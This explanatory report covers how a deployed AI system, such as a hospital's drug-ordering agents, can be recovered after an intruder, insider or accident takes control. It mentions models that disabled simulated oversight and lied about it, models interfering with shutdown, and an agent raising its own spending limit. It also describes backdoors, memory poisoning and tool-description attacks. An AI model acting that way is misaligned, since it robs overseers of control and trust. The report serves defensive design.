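# How developers can regain control of deployed AI systems, and the risks of building in the means

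## What it means to lose and regain control of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model, the computers that run it, the software that passes requests to it and, increasingly, tools that let it take actions such as placing an order, changing a record or moving a robot's arm. Administrative control is the power to start, stop and change the system, and to set permissions for it and its users. An engineer who can install a new version of a hospital's AI, or connect it to the pharmacy's ordering system, has administrative control, while a ward manager who asks it for next week's rota is only a user.

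A recovery mechanism is a means of restoring that power to its rightful holder when the ordinary administrator accounts no longer work or can no longer be trusted. Using it requires a recovery key, which may be a secret, a physical device or some other credential. Many people have a small-scale example in the printed codes that let them back into a locked email account, which also work for anyone who steals them.

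In a hypothetical case, a hospital group runs a developer's closed model on 1,000 servers at 20 sites. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The model drives AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. These agents can order drugs and schedule staff. One morning, someone else has control of the administrator accounts. That person can raise the limits on what the agents may order, lock out the group's engineers and create spare accounts for later use, while the wards still need drugs and staff.

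### Stopping, rolling back and recalling

Switching everything off may be the right first move, but it doesn't give anyone back control, because the intruder's accounts and anything the intruder installed survive a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which halts an incident by cutting off the computing, network or power that a system needs, from threat neutralisation, which removes the cause. Lifting containment before neutralising the threat brings back the original problem. The framework concerns catastrophes much larger than a hospital break-in, and nobody has tried it in such a catastrophe, but the order of these two steps follows ordinary practice in computer security, where responders contain an attack, then eradicate it, then restore service.

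Rolling back means replacing the current version with an earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model then in ChatGPT, as a case where a developer needed that option. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI was still in control of the system and only had to replace a bad version, whereas in the hospital the software may be fine and the problem is the intruder. Rolling the hospital's servers back to last Tuesday would also bring back the security hole they had then and, if the intruder arrived on Monday, the intruder's accounts. A rollback helps only when it leads to a known-good state, which is a recorded version of software, weights and settings that engineers can use to restore a system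 and check it. Someone must also close the intruder's original way in.

Recall is a legal concept, and its aim differs from that of recovery. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Once deployers have a system, a recall is any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal is the earlier step of keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A successful recall leaves the hospital group without its AI system, while a successful recovery gives the system back. A recall also assumes that someone can still control the machines.

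Recovery therefore involves more than restoring the right people's access. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on agents with broad access to tools, divides it into attribution (finding out who did what), containment (isolating the damage), revocation (cancelling credentials) and repair. It recommends that developers specify these steps at deployment, because improvising them after an incident is too late. The recommendation is drawn from other research and has not been tested, but the hospital example makes it plausible. Suppose the intruder altered stock records at one site. Ordering agents elsewhere may have relied on those records and bought the wrong quantities, and other agents may have planned around the deliveries. Regaining control of the accounts would not cancel those orders. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that one unauthorised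 access early in a chain of agents may taint every later result, so the operator needs records that link each result to its source.

### Who holds the machines

How much a developer can do about any of this depends heavily on where the model runs.

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own service, where customers send requests over the internet and the model stays on machines that the developer owns or rents. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the available measures into five groups: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone calls the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The developer can also watch for abuse and repair the model for every customer at once. All of this depends on the developer's administrator accounts being secure, because an intruder who controlled them could do the same things.

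In a customer-held deployment, the AI system runs on machines that the customer owns or controls, as at the hospital group. The usual scales of openness omit this case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, lists seven levels of access, from fully closed models to fully open ones, and none is a closed model on a customer's own servers. Yet the arrangement is common enough to have come up in a federal court case.

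In early 2026 the US government designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its model, Claude. The government's risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to the deployed model, meaning a way in that bypasses the ordinary access controls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government later backed away from this claim, and that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The version for national security users includes a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The restrictions are purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the military uses the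 model.

*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a news report on the court filings, quotes a company declaration that Anthropic could supply even updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. The declaration comes from an interested party, but the court found no dispute on the central point. This arrangement is good for a customer worried about interference from its supplier, but it also means that Anthropic could not take those systems back if an intruder seized them. In 2023, O'Brien and his co-authors described five kinds of measure that work only while the developer controls access, and for that reason they warned developers to be careful with partners that hold model weights.

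Devices such as delivery robots and self-driving vehicles fall between these two. If the device uses a model on the developer's service, the developer can cut off or replace that model as it would for any other customer. If the model runs on the device, the developer must send a software update, and the device has to be connected and accept it. A robot in a basement may have no connection for days. Stopping a device can also be physically dangerous, for example when a vehicle halts in a motorway lane. The owner, or a thief, can also open the casing and work on the electronics directly.

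A developer that openly releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to regain control of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it, remove its safety features, connect it to tools and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. An organisation that runs such a model can still build a recovery mechanism for its own machines, but it can't expect one from the developer.

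### How control is lost

An outside intruder has no legitimate access and gets in by stealing a password, deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Copying the model's weights is a serious theft, but the developer still administers its own machines afterwards, and no recovery mechanism will bring the copy back. The developer loses administrative control if the intruder changes the permissions and locks out the administrators, and recovery exists to reverse that loss.

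An insider is a person or an AI agent with legitimate access who could misuse it. A dishonest engineer at the hospital group does not need to steal a password, and their actions may look like normal work in the logs. Insiders may also know where the recovery key is, and some may hold it.

AI agents can exceed the authority they were given, as they did in several incidents in 2026. The hospital's ordering agent might find a credential in a configuration file and use it to raise its own spending limit, without any person doing anything wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Because that instruction encourages such behavior, the experiments are weak evidence of how often agents would do this in normal work, but they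 do show that a model can do it. One precaution from *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* is to check each agent's permission separately, so that an agent does not inherit access just because the agent that called it was entitled to it.

People can be locked out of a system by accident, for example when the only administrator leaves without sharing the password, a certificate expires, or a faulty update breaks the login page. The agents may keep ordering drugs while nobody can change their instructions.

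These causes call for conflicting designs. Keeping spare keys in several places makes it easier to recover from a lock-out, but guarding against intruders and insiders means having as few keys as possible. Gruetzemacher observes that an adversary, unlike an accident, adapts to the response. An intruder will therefore look for the recovery mechanism, to use it or to break it. The hospital's engineers may not know at first which problem they have, because a rejected password looks the same in either case.

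### The wider meaning of "loss of control"

In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to something larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead used the wording "no clear path to regaining control". Under the newer wording, whether a scenario qualifies depends on how costly it would be to regain control, which depends partly on preparation. An organisation that built the means beforehand might retake the same runaway system far more easily than one that did not.

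Other definitions of loss of control use different criteria. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). This definition is close to losing administrative control, and it has no cost threshold. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works, found the existing definitions too diverse to reconcile, and proposed three degrees instead. "Deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

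Recovery of a deployed system is a narrower subject than these. It concerns a particular system with an identifiable rightful holder, running on machines that someone can locate. It excludes a model that has copied itself onto unknown computers around the world, and a society's gradual dependence on AI for its decisions. Most recovery cases would count as deviations on Apollo's scale, though a week of disruption at 20 hospitals could still kill people. Recovery also includes cases that the 2026 definition would leave out. The hospital's system is under somebody's control, the intruder's, so it would not meet that definition however much it cost to get back.

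### Signing keys and the root of trust

If the intruder has the administrator accounts, the hospital's remaining means of recovery is usually cryptographic. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to produce digital signatures for files. Each server stores a matching public number, which lets it check that a signature came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered the file since, but does not let it produce signatures. A server that runs only signed software will not run a program the intruder wrote, even if the intruder has the administrator's password.

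This works as long as the program that does the checking is intact. An intruder with enough control over a server could replace that program with one that approves everything. So an earlier program, which runs when the machine starts, has to check it, and a still earlier one has to check that. This chain of checks starts with the root of trust, a small piece of hardware or firmware (software built into a device) whose correctness every later check depends on. Manufacturers commonly put it in memory that ordinary software cannot rewrite, or on a separate chip.

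Nothing on the machine checks the root of trust, which makes it worth attacking. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists its compromise among the attacks that chip security has long tried to prevent, and adds that AI hardware will need protection from people with physical access and a motive to tamper. The signing key needs at least as much protection, because someone who steals it can write software that all 1,000 servers will accept as genuine, whereas someone who steals a hospital administrator's password controls the servers until the group finds a way to cancel it. A signature shows only who approved the software, not whether it is safe, and an old version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature.

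### Three questions for any design

Designers of a recovery mechanism have to decide who can trigger it. This could be the hospital group, the developer, the company that made the servers, or some combination of them. Multi-party authorisation requires approval for an action from at least a set number of named people or bodies, such as three out of five. Physical-access gating uses hardware to limit recovery to someone present at the machine or at the vault that holds the key. Recovering a system this way across 20 sites could require a lot of travel.

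It also has to settle what recovery can do once triggered, because whoever captures the mechanism gains the same powers it gives the hospital. Recovery might only cut the agents off from the pharmacy, or it might wipe every server and reinstall a known-good state. It might also work through a lease, a permission to run that expires at a set time unless someone renews it.

The remaining question is who can turn off the developer's access, temporarily or permanently. If the hospital's administrators can, so can the intruder who has their accounts. If only the developer can, the hospital has given another company access to its servers and cannot revoke it.

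## How a recovery mechanism takes back a machine that no longer obeys

Engineers normally administer a server through its operating system, the software that runs every other program on it. They use it to stop programs, install files and delete accounts. An intruder who controls the operating system can make it ignore these commands or report success when nothing has happened. Recovery therefore has to start from hardware and firmware that the operating system cannot change.

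Recovery takes six steps. The machine authenticates the recovery request, and something outside the running software interrupts it. Engineers then restore a known-good state, replace every credential that the old system held, and have the machine prove to a remote party what it now runs. Finally, they return it to service in stages. Most of this is ordinary server security, but an AI system has more parts to restore and often holds more credentials.

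### Protecting, detecting and recovering firmware

Reinstalling the operating system is not enough if the intruder has also changed the firmware beneath it. OpenPROT's technical specification *Firmware Resiliency* warns that malicious code at this level can evade ordinary security measures. A server may also have a lot of firmware to check. The draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) notes that one system may have tens or hundreds of small controllers, including those in disks, network cards and the graphics processors that do most of the computing for AI models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the final guidelines, SP 800-193, in May 2018. NIST says their purpose is to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect such changes and recover from attacks.

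Under the draft's protection rules, firmware accepts an update only if the update has a valid signature or someone physically at the machine approves it. Detection catches changes that get through anyway. Before running firmware, the machine checks its signature or its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered. Recovery then replaces corrupted firmware with an authentic copy, which the machine downloads or stores apart from the firmware in use. A successful attack on the running firmware must not, by itself, make recovery impossible.

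Updating, detection and recovery each depend on a root of trust. The draft requires that operating system software be unable to interfere with any of them, and that firmware treat whatever it receives from the operating system as untrusted. It calls a machine "resilient" only if every device needed to start and run it meets all the guidelines, because one essential device that cannot recover may leave the whole machine permanently unusable.

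Automatic detection might find nothing wrong at the hospital group, because the intruder has used real administrator accounts to change permissions and every piece of firmware may still carry a valid signature. For such cases, the draft recommends that administrators be able to force a recovery even when no check has failed. But its scheme covers only firmware and the settings that firmware needs, so the hospital group needs other means to restore the operating system, the model and the data.

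### Authenticating the request

A forced recovery can erase a server, so the machine has to check who is requesting it. Regenscheid distinguishes authentic software from software that someone has permission to install. The manufacturer's signature usually shows authenticity, while permission usually comes from the machine's owner. An image (a complete copy of the software, ready to install) signed by the AI developer is authentic, but the hospital group should decide whether 1,000 servers stop work this afternoon to install it.

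If a machine did not check permission, anyone who could reach it could wipe it with genuine software. The check cannot rely on ordinary administrator accounts, since the intruder has those. The hospital could keep a recovery key offline and use it to sign a request listing the servers and the software version to install. Each server would hold the matching public key in protected firmware. The request should have an expiry time or include a fresh random number from the server, so that an intruder who recorded it could not reuse it later.

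The rules about who may order a recovery need the same protection as the key, since changing them is another way to block recovery. The draft forbids a device from relying on policies stored among its settings to recover those settings. It also tells designers to plan for a missing policy, for example by building in a fixed order in which the device tries the last good state, then an earlier one, then a remote copy, then the factory defaults.

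### Interrupting the machine from outside

Most servers have a second, much smaller computer on the main circuit board, called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and it keeps running while the server is off. Data centre staff use it to manage servers remotely, and they can also use it to regain control of a server whose operating system is hostile.

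An engineer connects to the controller over a network kept separate from ordinary traffic and orders it to cut the server's power. Controllers can usually also request an orderly shutdown, but the operating system has to carry that out and may not. The engineer then sets the server to start from a clean image supplied over the network instead of from its own disk. The server's firmware checks the image's signature and runs an installer, which erases the disk and writes a new operating system. The old system doesn't run at any point after the power cut, so it can't interfere.

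This works only if the intruder has not also taken over the controller. On many servers, anyone with administrator rights on the operating system can also change the controller's settings and add accounts to it, so the hospital would have to block that access in advance. Controllers have also had serious flaws. According to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, the protections in SP 800-193 extend to the controller's firmware. They make the firmware harder for an intruder to replace but don't protect against a stolen controller password.

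If engineers restored files without first interrupting the old system, they and the intruder's program would both be changing the machine at once. For example, the engineers might delete an account and the program might create it again. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by Google staff (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), explains that components that install their own updates are a particular problem because a maliciously modified one may block its own replacement.

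Cutting the power erases whatever was in the server's working memory, which may include evidence of how the intruder got in, and reinstalling destroys more. Regenscheid recommends keeping copies of attacked firmware where practical. The hospital could set aside a few servers for investigators and wipe the rest.

Stopping the computer can also differ from stopping what it controls. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft proposal from Wybe Labs for governing autonomous robots, separates withdrawing a robot's authority to act from physically stopping it. The same distinction helps at the hospital, where the pharmacy can refuse all orders from the agents, at all 20 sites at once, while the servers are still on. Pharmacists and ward staff then order by phone and on paper. Engineers start cutting power only after that, so no site loses its ordering system before it has a substitute. If the pharmacy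 refused orders one site at a time, the intruder would have warning at the other 19.

### Why the AI system should have no say

The reasons for bypassing a hostile operating system also apply to the AI system running on it. In some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A recovery mechanism should therefore not depend on the model's cooperation, even though it is unclear how often a deployed model would interfere, or why. An agent might also fail to stop because an intruder has rewritten its instructions or because it has crashed, and cutting the power works in all of these cases.

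Asking the agents to stop before cutting their power could spare staff some work afterwards, because an agent halfway through an order could finish or cancel it and list the tasks it had open. The hospital can give the agents two minutes to do this, then cut the power whatever they reply. Engineers should check any list the agents produce against the pharmacy's own records.

The agents must also be unable to reach the recovery mechanism. An agent that schedules staff doesn't need to connect to the management network or have write access to the backups. If it can do either, the hospital is still relying on the agent's good behaviour.

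### What "known-good" means for an AI system

An ordinary server's known-good state is mostly a set of programs and settings. An AI system's behaviour also depends on several other parts, some of them much harder to check than others.

The model's weights are relatively easy to check, despite their size, because they don't change between releases. Engineers can record a hash of each file and compare it later. If a hash doesn't match, they should replace the weights instead of trying to repair them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, describes BadAgent, an attack that uses extra training to plant hidden behaviour in a model and a trigger to set it off later. The original study tested further training on clean data as a remedy, but the review rated its protection as limited. A matching hash shows only that the weights haven't changed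 since the hash was recorded, so it can't reveal corruption that was already there.

Prompts, the standing instructions that define the model's job, are short text files. An intruder could redirect the ordering agent's spending without touching the weights by adding one sentence instructing it to prefer a certain supplier. Tool permissions, which set what each agent may do and up to what limit, matter just as much. In the hospital case, the intruder could have raised those limits. Engineers can hash the prompts and permissions, put the hashes in a signed list with those of the weights, and check every server against the list.

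The list should include the descriptions that tell a model what each tool does, because models read them as guidance. Of the 284 attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 33 hid something in a tool's description and took effect when the agent chose or used that tool. Some tools also behave well during inspection but change after deployment. If another company runs the tool as a service, the hospital can hash the description it receives but not the software on that company's machines.

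Agent memory, the notes that an agent keeps from one task to the next, is meant to change, so no recorded hash will match it for long. Eide and Holt point out the same difficulty for models with add-on weights, for models that continue to learn, and for models that look up stored documents. They propose to define a region of acceptable states in place of a single state. If *B* is that region and *S(t)* is the state of the system at time *t*, the deviation is the distance from *S(t)* to the nearest point of *B*:

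$$\Delta(t) = \inf_{b \in B} \lVert S(t) - b \rVert$$

The deviation is zero as long as the system stays inside the region. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can measure the deviation as a single number, and that in practice an operator would watch substitutes, such as statistics on the model's outputs. Their paper presents a design but no trial of it. The hospital could still use the idea by accepting any memory entry that records a delivery and rejecting any entry that contains an instruction about spending limits.

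Such rules will miss some things. Poisoned memory usually does nothing until an agent recalls it, as in 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and stored documents catalogued by Truong-Le and colleagues. For one of those attacks, AgentPoison, the original study tested two defences, a filter for unusual text and a rewording of the agent's queries. Truong-Le and colleagues rated both as limited. It is safer to delete everything the agents have noted since the break-in, or since the earliest date it could have happened, although they will also lose some useful information, such as which supplier closes on Fridays.

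The hospital cannot treat its stock records that way. *Data Integrity*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), says recovered data should be accurate, complete and free of malware. Last Tuesday's backup may be free of malware, but it will be incomplete, because the wards have used drugs every day since. The pharmacy would have to restore it, add later deliveries from the suppliers' own invoices, and count the shelves at the site where the intruder altered the records. It also needs to know beforehand that the backup works. NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026), written for computers that control physical equipment, tells operators to make regular backups and test them.

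Recovery requires records made while the system was still working properly. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists verification, signing and version control of models and related files as necessary in every phase, from design to operation.

### Old versions with known holes

Rolling back may reopen a security hole, as it would at the hospital. But *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in Google's book, warns that a new release that fixes a vulnerability may also make the system less reliable.

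Adkins and colleagues find fault with two simple policies. If a machine accepts any old version, anyone who can trigger a rollback can reopen a known hole, and the older or more obvious the hole, the more likely someone has already built a reliable tool to exploit it. If the machine refuses all old versions, engineers cannot return to a release they know is stable. When an update turns out to be faulty, they have to build another release and hope it works, which requires a functioning build system that they may not have at the time.

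One compromise is a list of forbidden versions. Another is a security version number, which is separate from the ordinary version number. In one scheme, it goes up only when a release fixes a serious hole, and each machine stores the lowest security number it will accept. Suppose releases 40 and 41 of the hospital's software both have security number 6, and release 42 fixes a serious hole and has number 7. The engineers install 42 but leave the minimum at 6 for a week. If 42 keeps crashing, they can go back to 41, but during that week anyone who can force a rollback can still exploit the hole. Once the engineers trust 42, they raise the minimum to 7, and from then on no server will run 40 or 41, even though both have valid signatures.

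The machine must store the minimum version number where the operating system cannot write to it. Otherwise, an intruder could lower the number and reinstall the version with the security hole, or raise it to 99 and make the hospital's servers reject every existing version.

If the intruder got in through the hole in release 41, the hospital should take its data from last Tuesday's backup but its software from release 42. Reinstalling release 41 would risk what Regenscheid calls an "attack/recovery cycle", in which the machine recovers to the version the attacker has already exploited. Sometimes only an old image is available, so the draft suggests recovering in stages. The server would start from the old image with no connection except to the update service, install the current release, and only then rejoin the hospital's network.

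Setting a minimum version is even harder for a model. A security hole in ordinary software is usually either fixed or not, but a newer model may resist malicious instructions better while making more mistakes with drug names. The hospital would have to decide which matters more before it could set the minimum.

### Replacing the credentials

A restored server is clean, but the intruder may still have copies of its passwords, access tokens and private keys. If the hospital restored every machine without changing these credentials, the intruder could log in again within minutes, and the login would look normal in the logs.

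The intruder gets any new credentials issued while the old system is still running. The services that accept the old credentials should cancel them early, because cancelling them on the hospital's servers has no effect on a copy elsewhere. The pharmacy, the staff database and the suppliers each have to stop accepting them and close any spare accounts that the intruder created there.

AI agents make this job larger because every tool they use may need its own credential. If each of the 1,000 servers held five, the hospital would have 5,000 to replace, which is too many to do by hand. Agents may also have copied passwords into their notes or logs, so a restored memory can contain secrets that nobody listed. Credentials that expire automatically after a few hours would leave fewer to find.

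If the intruder has stolen a signing key, the servers also need a way to stop trusting it, and Regenscheid describes two. The manufacturer can arrange keys in a hierarchy, so that a more closely guarded key can replace the stolen one, or it can include a new list of trusted keys when it updates or recovers the firmware. Both require a list of trusted keys that can change, which Regenscheid acknowledges is easier to tamper with than a permanent one. With a permanent list, however, a single stolen key would compromise the machine for the rest of its life.

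### Proving what a machine now runs

After the reinstallation, an engineer at the hospital group's head office sees 1,000 servers reporting that they are healthy. A server that missed the reinstallation and still runs the intruder's software could report the same. Remote attestation lets a machine give a distant party evidence of what software it has started, without that party having to trust the software.

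It relies on a root of trust, usually in a separate security chip. As the server starts, each program computes the hash of the next one and sends it to the chip before handing over control. The chip has a register, a small store for one number, that software can add to but not overwrite. Each addition combines the old value with the new hash and hashes the result:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \parallel H(\text{next program}))$$

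Here *H* is the hash function, and the two bars join one value to the end of another. The final number therefore depends on every program and the order in which they started. A malicious program that runs later cannot remove its own trace, because nobody can compute an addition that sets the register to a chosen value.

A separate computer, the verifier, then sends the server a random number it has never used before. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one the known-good software should produce. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer recorded before the break-in. The hospital also needs a record of which chip belongs to which server, or a compromised server could pass the number to a clean server and return that server's answer.

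The verifier can withhold the new credentials from each server until that server passes the check. A server that someone forgot to reinstall would then be unable to access the pharmacy, even if nobody noticed the mistake.

Attestation gives evidence only about what the machine loaded. If an intruder exploits a flaw an hour after the server starts, the register may not change. The check covers the model's weights and prompts only if one of the measured programs also hashes them. Attestation also depends on the chip being sound, and because the chip is the root of trust, nothing else on the machine checks it.

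### Returning to service in stages

The hospital now has clean servers, and staff who have been ordering drugs on paper for two days want them back in service. If all 20 sites came back at once while the intruder's way in was still open, the hospital could lose them all again. Even without an intruder, the ordering agents might all respond to two days of falling stock by placing large orders in the same minute.

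A more careful return begins with one site. The agents there can read stock records and suggest orders, but a pharmacist places them. Later the agents may place small orders themselves, then orders up to the normal limit, and then the next site starts. At Google, the teams that run a system also recover it, and a remediation lead coordinates a checklist with the person in charge of the incident to keep the recovery in line with the investigation. The hospital would need that coordination if investigators found on the third day that the break-in began a week earlier than anyone thought, because last Tuesday's backup would no longer be safe to use.

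Regenscheid notes that fully automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many machines, but manual recovery lets an administrator look at what happened and decide what to do. The hospital could recover the first site by hand and, once the procedure worked there, automate it for the other 19.

Before each stage, engineers should try the intruder's method against the restored system. Eide and Holt make a similar rule for robots, under which any confirmed failure that led to a new certified state becomes a compulsory test for that state. A first day without problems is weaker evidence that the restoration worked, because all 19 hidden triggers catalogued by Truong-Le and colleagues do nothing until a particular condition occurs. At a hospital, that condition might be the end of the month or an order for a certain drug. Engineers should therefore keep the old logs and backups for some time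 after everything appears normal.

### How little research covers recovery

Researchers who study attacks on AI agents have focused mainly on keeping attackers out. Truong-Le and colleagues searched for papers, security advisories and incident reports up to July 2026, screened 186 sources and kept 98. Two people independently recorded every attack and safeguard in them, and their disagreements were then resolved. Of the 452 safeguards, 247 aimed to prevent attacks, 141 to detect them, 48 to contain the damage and 14 to correct it. Only two (0.4%) concerned recovery.

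That last figure depends on a narrow definition. The review counted logging, revocation, notification and incident response as recovery, but memory cleanup, rollback and replacing an agent as correction. The two categories together are closer to what the hospital needs, and they contain 16 safeguards, or 3.5%. The sorting was also uncertain. For safeguards that both people had recorded and classified, they initially chose the same category 69% of the time. On a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, they scored 0.41, where 1 is perfect. Reclassifying a handful of safeguards could double or triple the figure for recovery, but it would still be tiny.

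The review was also limited to publications about AI agents, so the long experience of recovering ordinary servers fell outside its scope. Much of that experience applies to an AI system's hardware, operating system and passwords. The shortage is of work on problems specific to agents, such as cleaning an agent's memory or tracing what a corrupted agent has told the others.

*Clawed and Dangerous* reached a similar result with a smaller and partly different method. Of the 12 defences for AI agents it compared, two addressed recovery, both only in part, and none protected the agent's memory. It also examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, and none measured how long an agent takes to recover after an attack or how quickly an operator can cancel its permissions. The hospital group would therefore have to measure these times itself, for instance by wiping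 and restoring the servers at one site on a quiet Sunday while the pharmacy takes orders by phone.

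## Permission to run that lapses unless it is renewed

Recovery as described so far begins with an engineer's order to cut a server's power. An intruder who can't forge that order may still block it, for example by changing the router settings at one hospital site so that nothing from head office reaches the management network. The servers there would keep running until somebody drove over and unplugged them.

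Under a lease, a server may run only while an issuer outside it, such as a small machine at head office, keeps renewing its permission. The issuer stops the server by not renewing, so an intruder can't keep the server running by blocking the issuer's messages. The drawback is that a broken cable or a failed issuer also stops healthy servers.

### A timer that an intruder cannot put off

Engineers have built a lease of this kind for devices much simpler than an AI server. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) presents CIDER, a recovery system for connected devices such as traffic lights, lift controllers and air-quality sensors. These devices are too cheap to include the separate management controller that a server has, and one owner may have thousands of them across a city. A central server, called the hub, manages them.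 In the paper's terms, the hub "dominates" a device if it can choose any software and force the device to run it within a bounded time, which for a traffic light might be an hour.

Each cycle starts with a reset, which returns the processor to a clean state regardless of what was running before. A small boot program runs first and, as in remote attestation, sends the hub a signed hash of the installed firmware together with a fresh random number from the hub. The hub replies with either a signed approval or a signed instruction to install a different version. Before starting the approved firmware, the boot program starts a timer and protects its own code and secret key with latches, which are hardware locks that software can close but only a reset can open.

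The timer lets the hub take the device back later. Many devices already have a watchdog timer, which restarts them if their software stops sending it regular signals. That helps after a crash, but an intruder's program can send the signals too. CIDER's authenticated watchdog timer resets the device unless it receives a ticket signed by the hub. Each ticket states how many seconds to delay the reset and includes a random number from the timer, so it works only once. The device's ordinary firmware can fetch the tickets even though an intruder may control it, because failing to fetch them only leads to a reset.

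When the hub stops issuing tickets, the timer runs out and resets the device. The boot program then queries the hub about the firmware again, and this time the hub instructs it to install a replacement.

Contacting the hub at every start takes time, so cooperative firmware can fetch a "boot ticket" in advance, which allows the next start without the network. This weakens the time limit, because compromised firmware that obtained a ticket before anyone noticed the break-in can survive one more reset and run for another full timer period. Xu and colleagues suggest a shorter timer to compensate.

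### What CIDER guarantees and what it costs

CIDER is meant to guarantee that the hub can force a reset within a known time, even if an intruder controls all of the device's ordinary firmware. Xu and colleagues argue for this from the design, and only the cryptographic library has a formal proof. They assume that the hardware works as specified, the critical code has no exploitable flaws, the hub is secure and the attacker has no physical access.

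It also assumes that nobody can block the network forever, because the device needs the network to fetch new firmware after the reset. The paper cites the security company Symantec, which observed that under 1% of flooding attacks of one kind lasted more than 24 hours in the third quarter of 2015. That is weak evidence for the hospital, where an intruder who controlled a site's router could block the network without flooding it and might stay unnoticed for days.

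Xu and colleagues tried CIDER on three small computers priced at about $240, $35 and $15. An external timer used a chip that cost less than $3, and they estimated a simpler one could cost less than $1. Starting up with a boot ticket took 0.27 and 0.48 seconds longer on the two faster machines and 4.3 seconds longer on the slowest. Fetching and installing a patch added 15 to 30 seconds. Even when the devices fetched a ticket every minute, programs ran less than 1% slower on average.

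The patch in these tests was only 4 kilobytes, but a large model's weights might take up 500 gigabytes. One server could download them in about seven minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but 50 servers sharing that connection would need more than five hours. The hospital should therefore keep a protected copy of the weights on each server, so that the boot program only has to check their hash.

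*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that CIDER's guarantee was too strong. It also examined Lazarus, a successor that moved the timer into a protected area of the main processor. Attackers could make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in the trusted firmware could prevent recovery altogether. The paper's proposed replacement first checks whether a network fault or an attack caused a disruption, and it provides a minimal service while an attack continues. In tests under network attack, devices using the replacement were available 99.95% of the time, compared with 1.66% for Lazarus. The 99.95% includes time when devices provided only the minimal service.

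### How long a lease should last

Suppose the hospital group fits a similar timer to its 1,000 servers, without boot tickets. Each lease lasts six hours, and restoring a server from its local copy takes 20 minutes. At noon, investigators discover the intruder and tell the issuer to stop renewing. A server that renewed at 11:59 will run until 17:59 and be back in a known-good state at 18:19. If *L* is the length of the lease and *R* the time to restore, the longest possible delay after the issuer refuses renewal is:

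$$T_{\max} = L + R = 6\text{ h} + 20\text{ min} = 6\text{ h }20\text{ min}$$

The time is counted from the issuer's refusal to renew, which may come long after the break-in. Requiring remote attestation before each renewal might not shorten that gap. Servers would still pass if the intruder had not changed the programs that attestation measures, and the issuer would keep renewing their leases until a person noticed something wrong.

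A shorter lease reduces the delay but leaves less time to repair the issuer. Suppose each server renews when three hours remain. At any moment, every healthy server then has between three and six hours left, and if the renewals are staggered, the servers are spread evenly over that range. Now the issuer fails for five hours. Servers that had less than five hours left when it failed will stop, and they make up two thirds of the total, or about 667 machines. If *m* is the time left when a server renews, an outage of length *D* (between *m* and *L*) stops this fraction of healthy servers:

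$$f = \frac{D - m}{L - m} = \frac{5 - 3}{6 - 3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The table shows how the result changes with the length of the lease if servers always renew at the halfway point.

| Length of lease | Longest delay until a refused server is restored | Longest issuer outage that stops no healthy server | Healthy servers stopped by a five-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 h 20 min | 30 min | All |
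| 6 hours | 6 h 20 min | 3 h | About two thirds |
| 12 hours | 12 h 20 min | 6 h | None |
| 24 hours | 24 h 20 min | 12 h | None |

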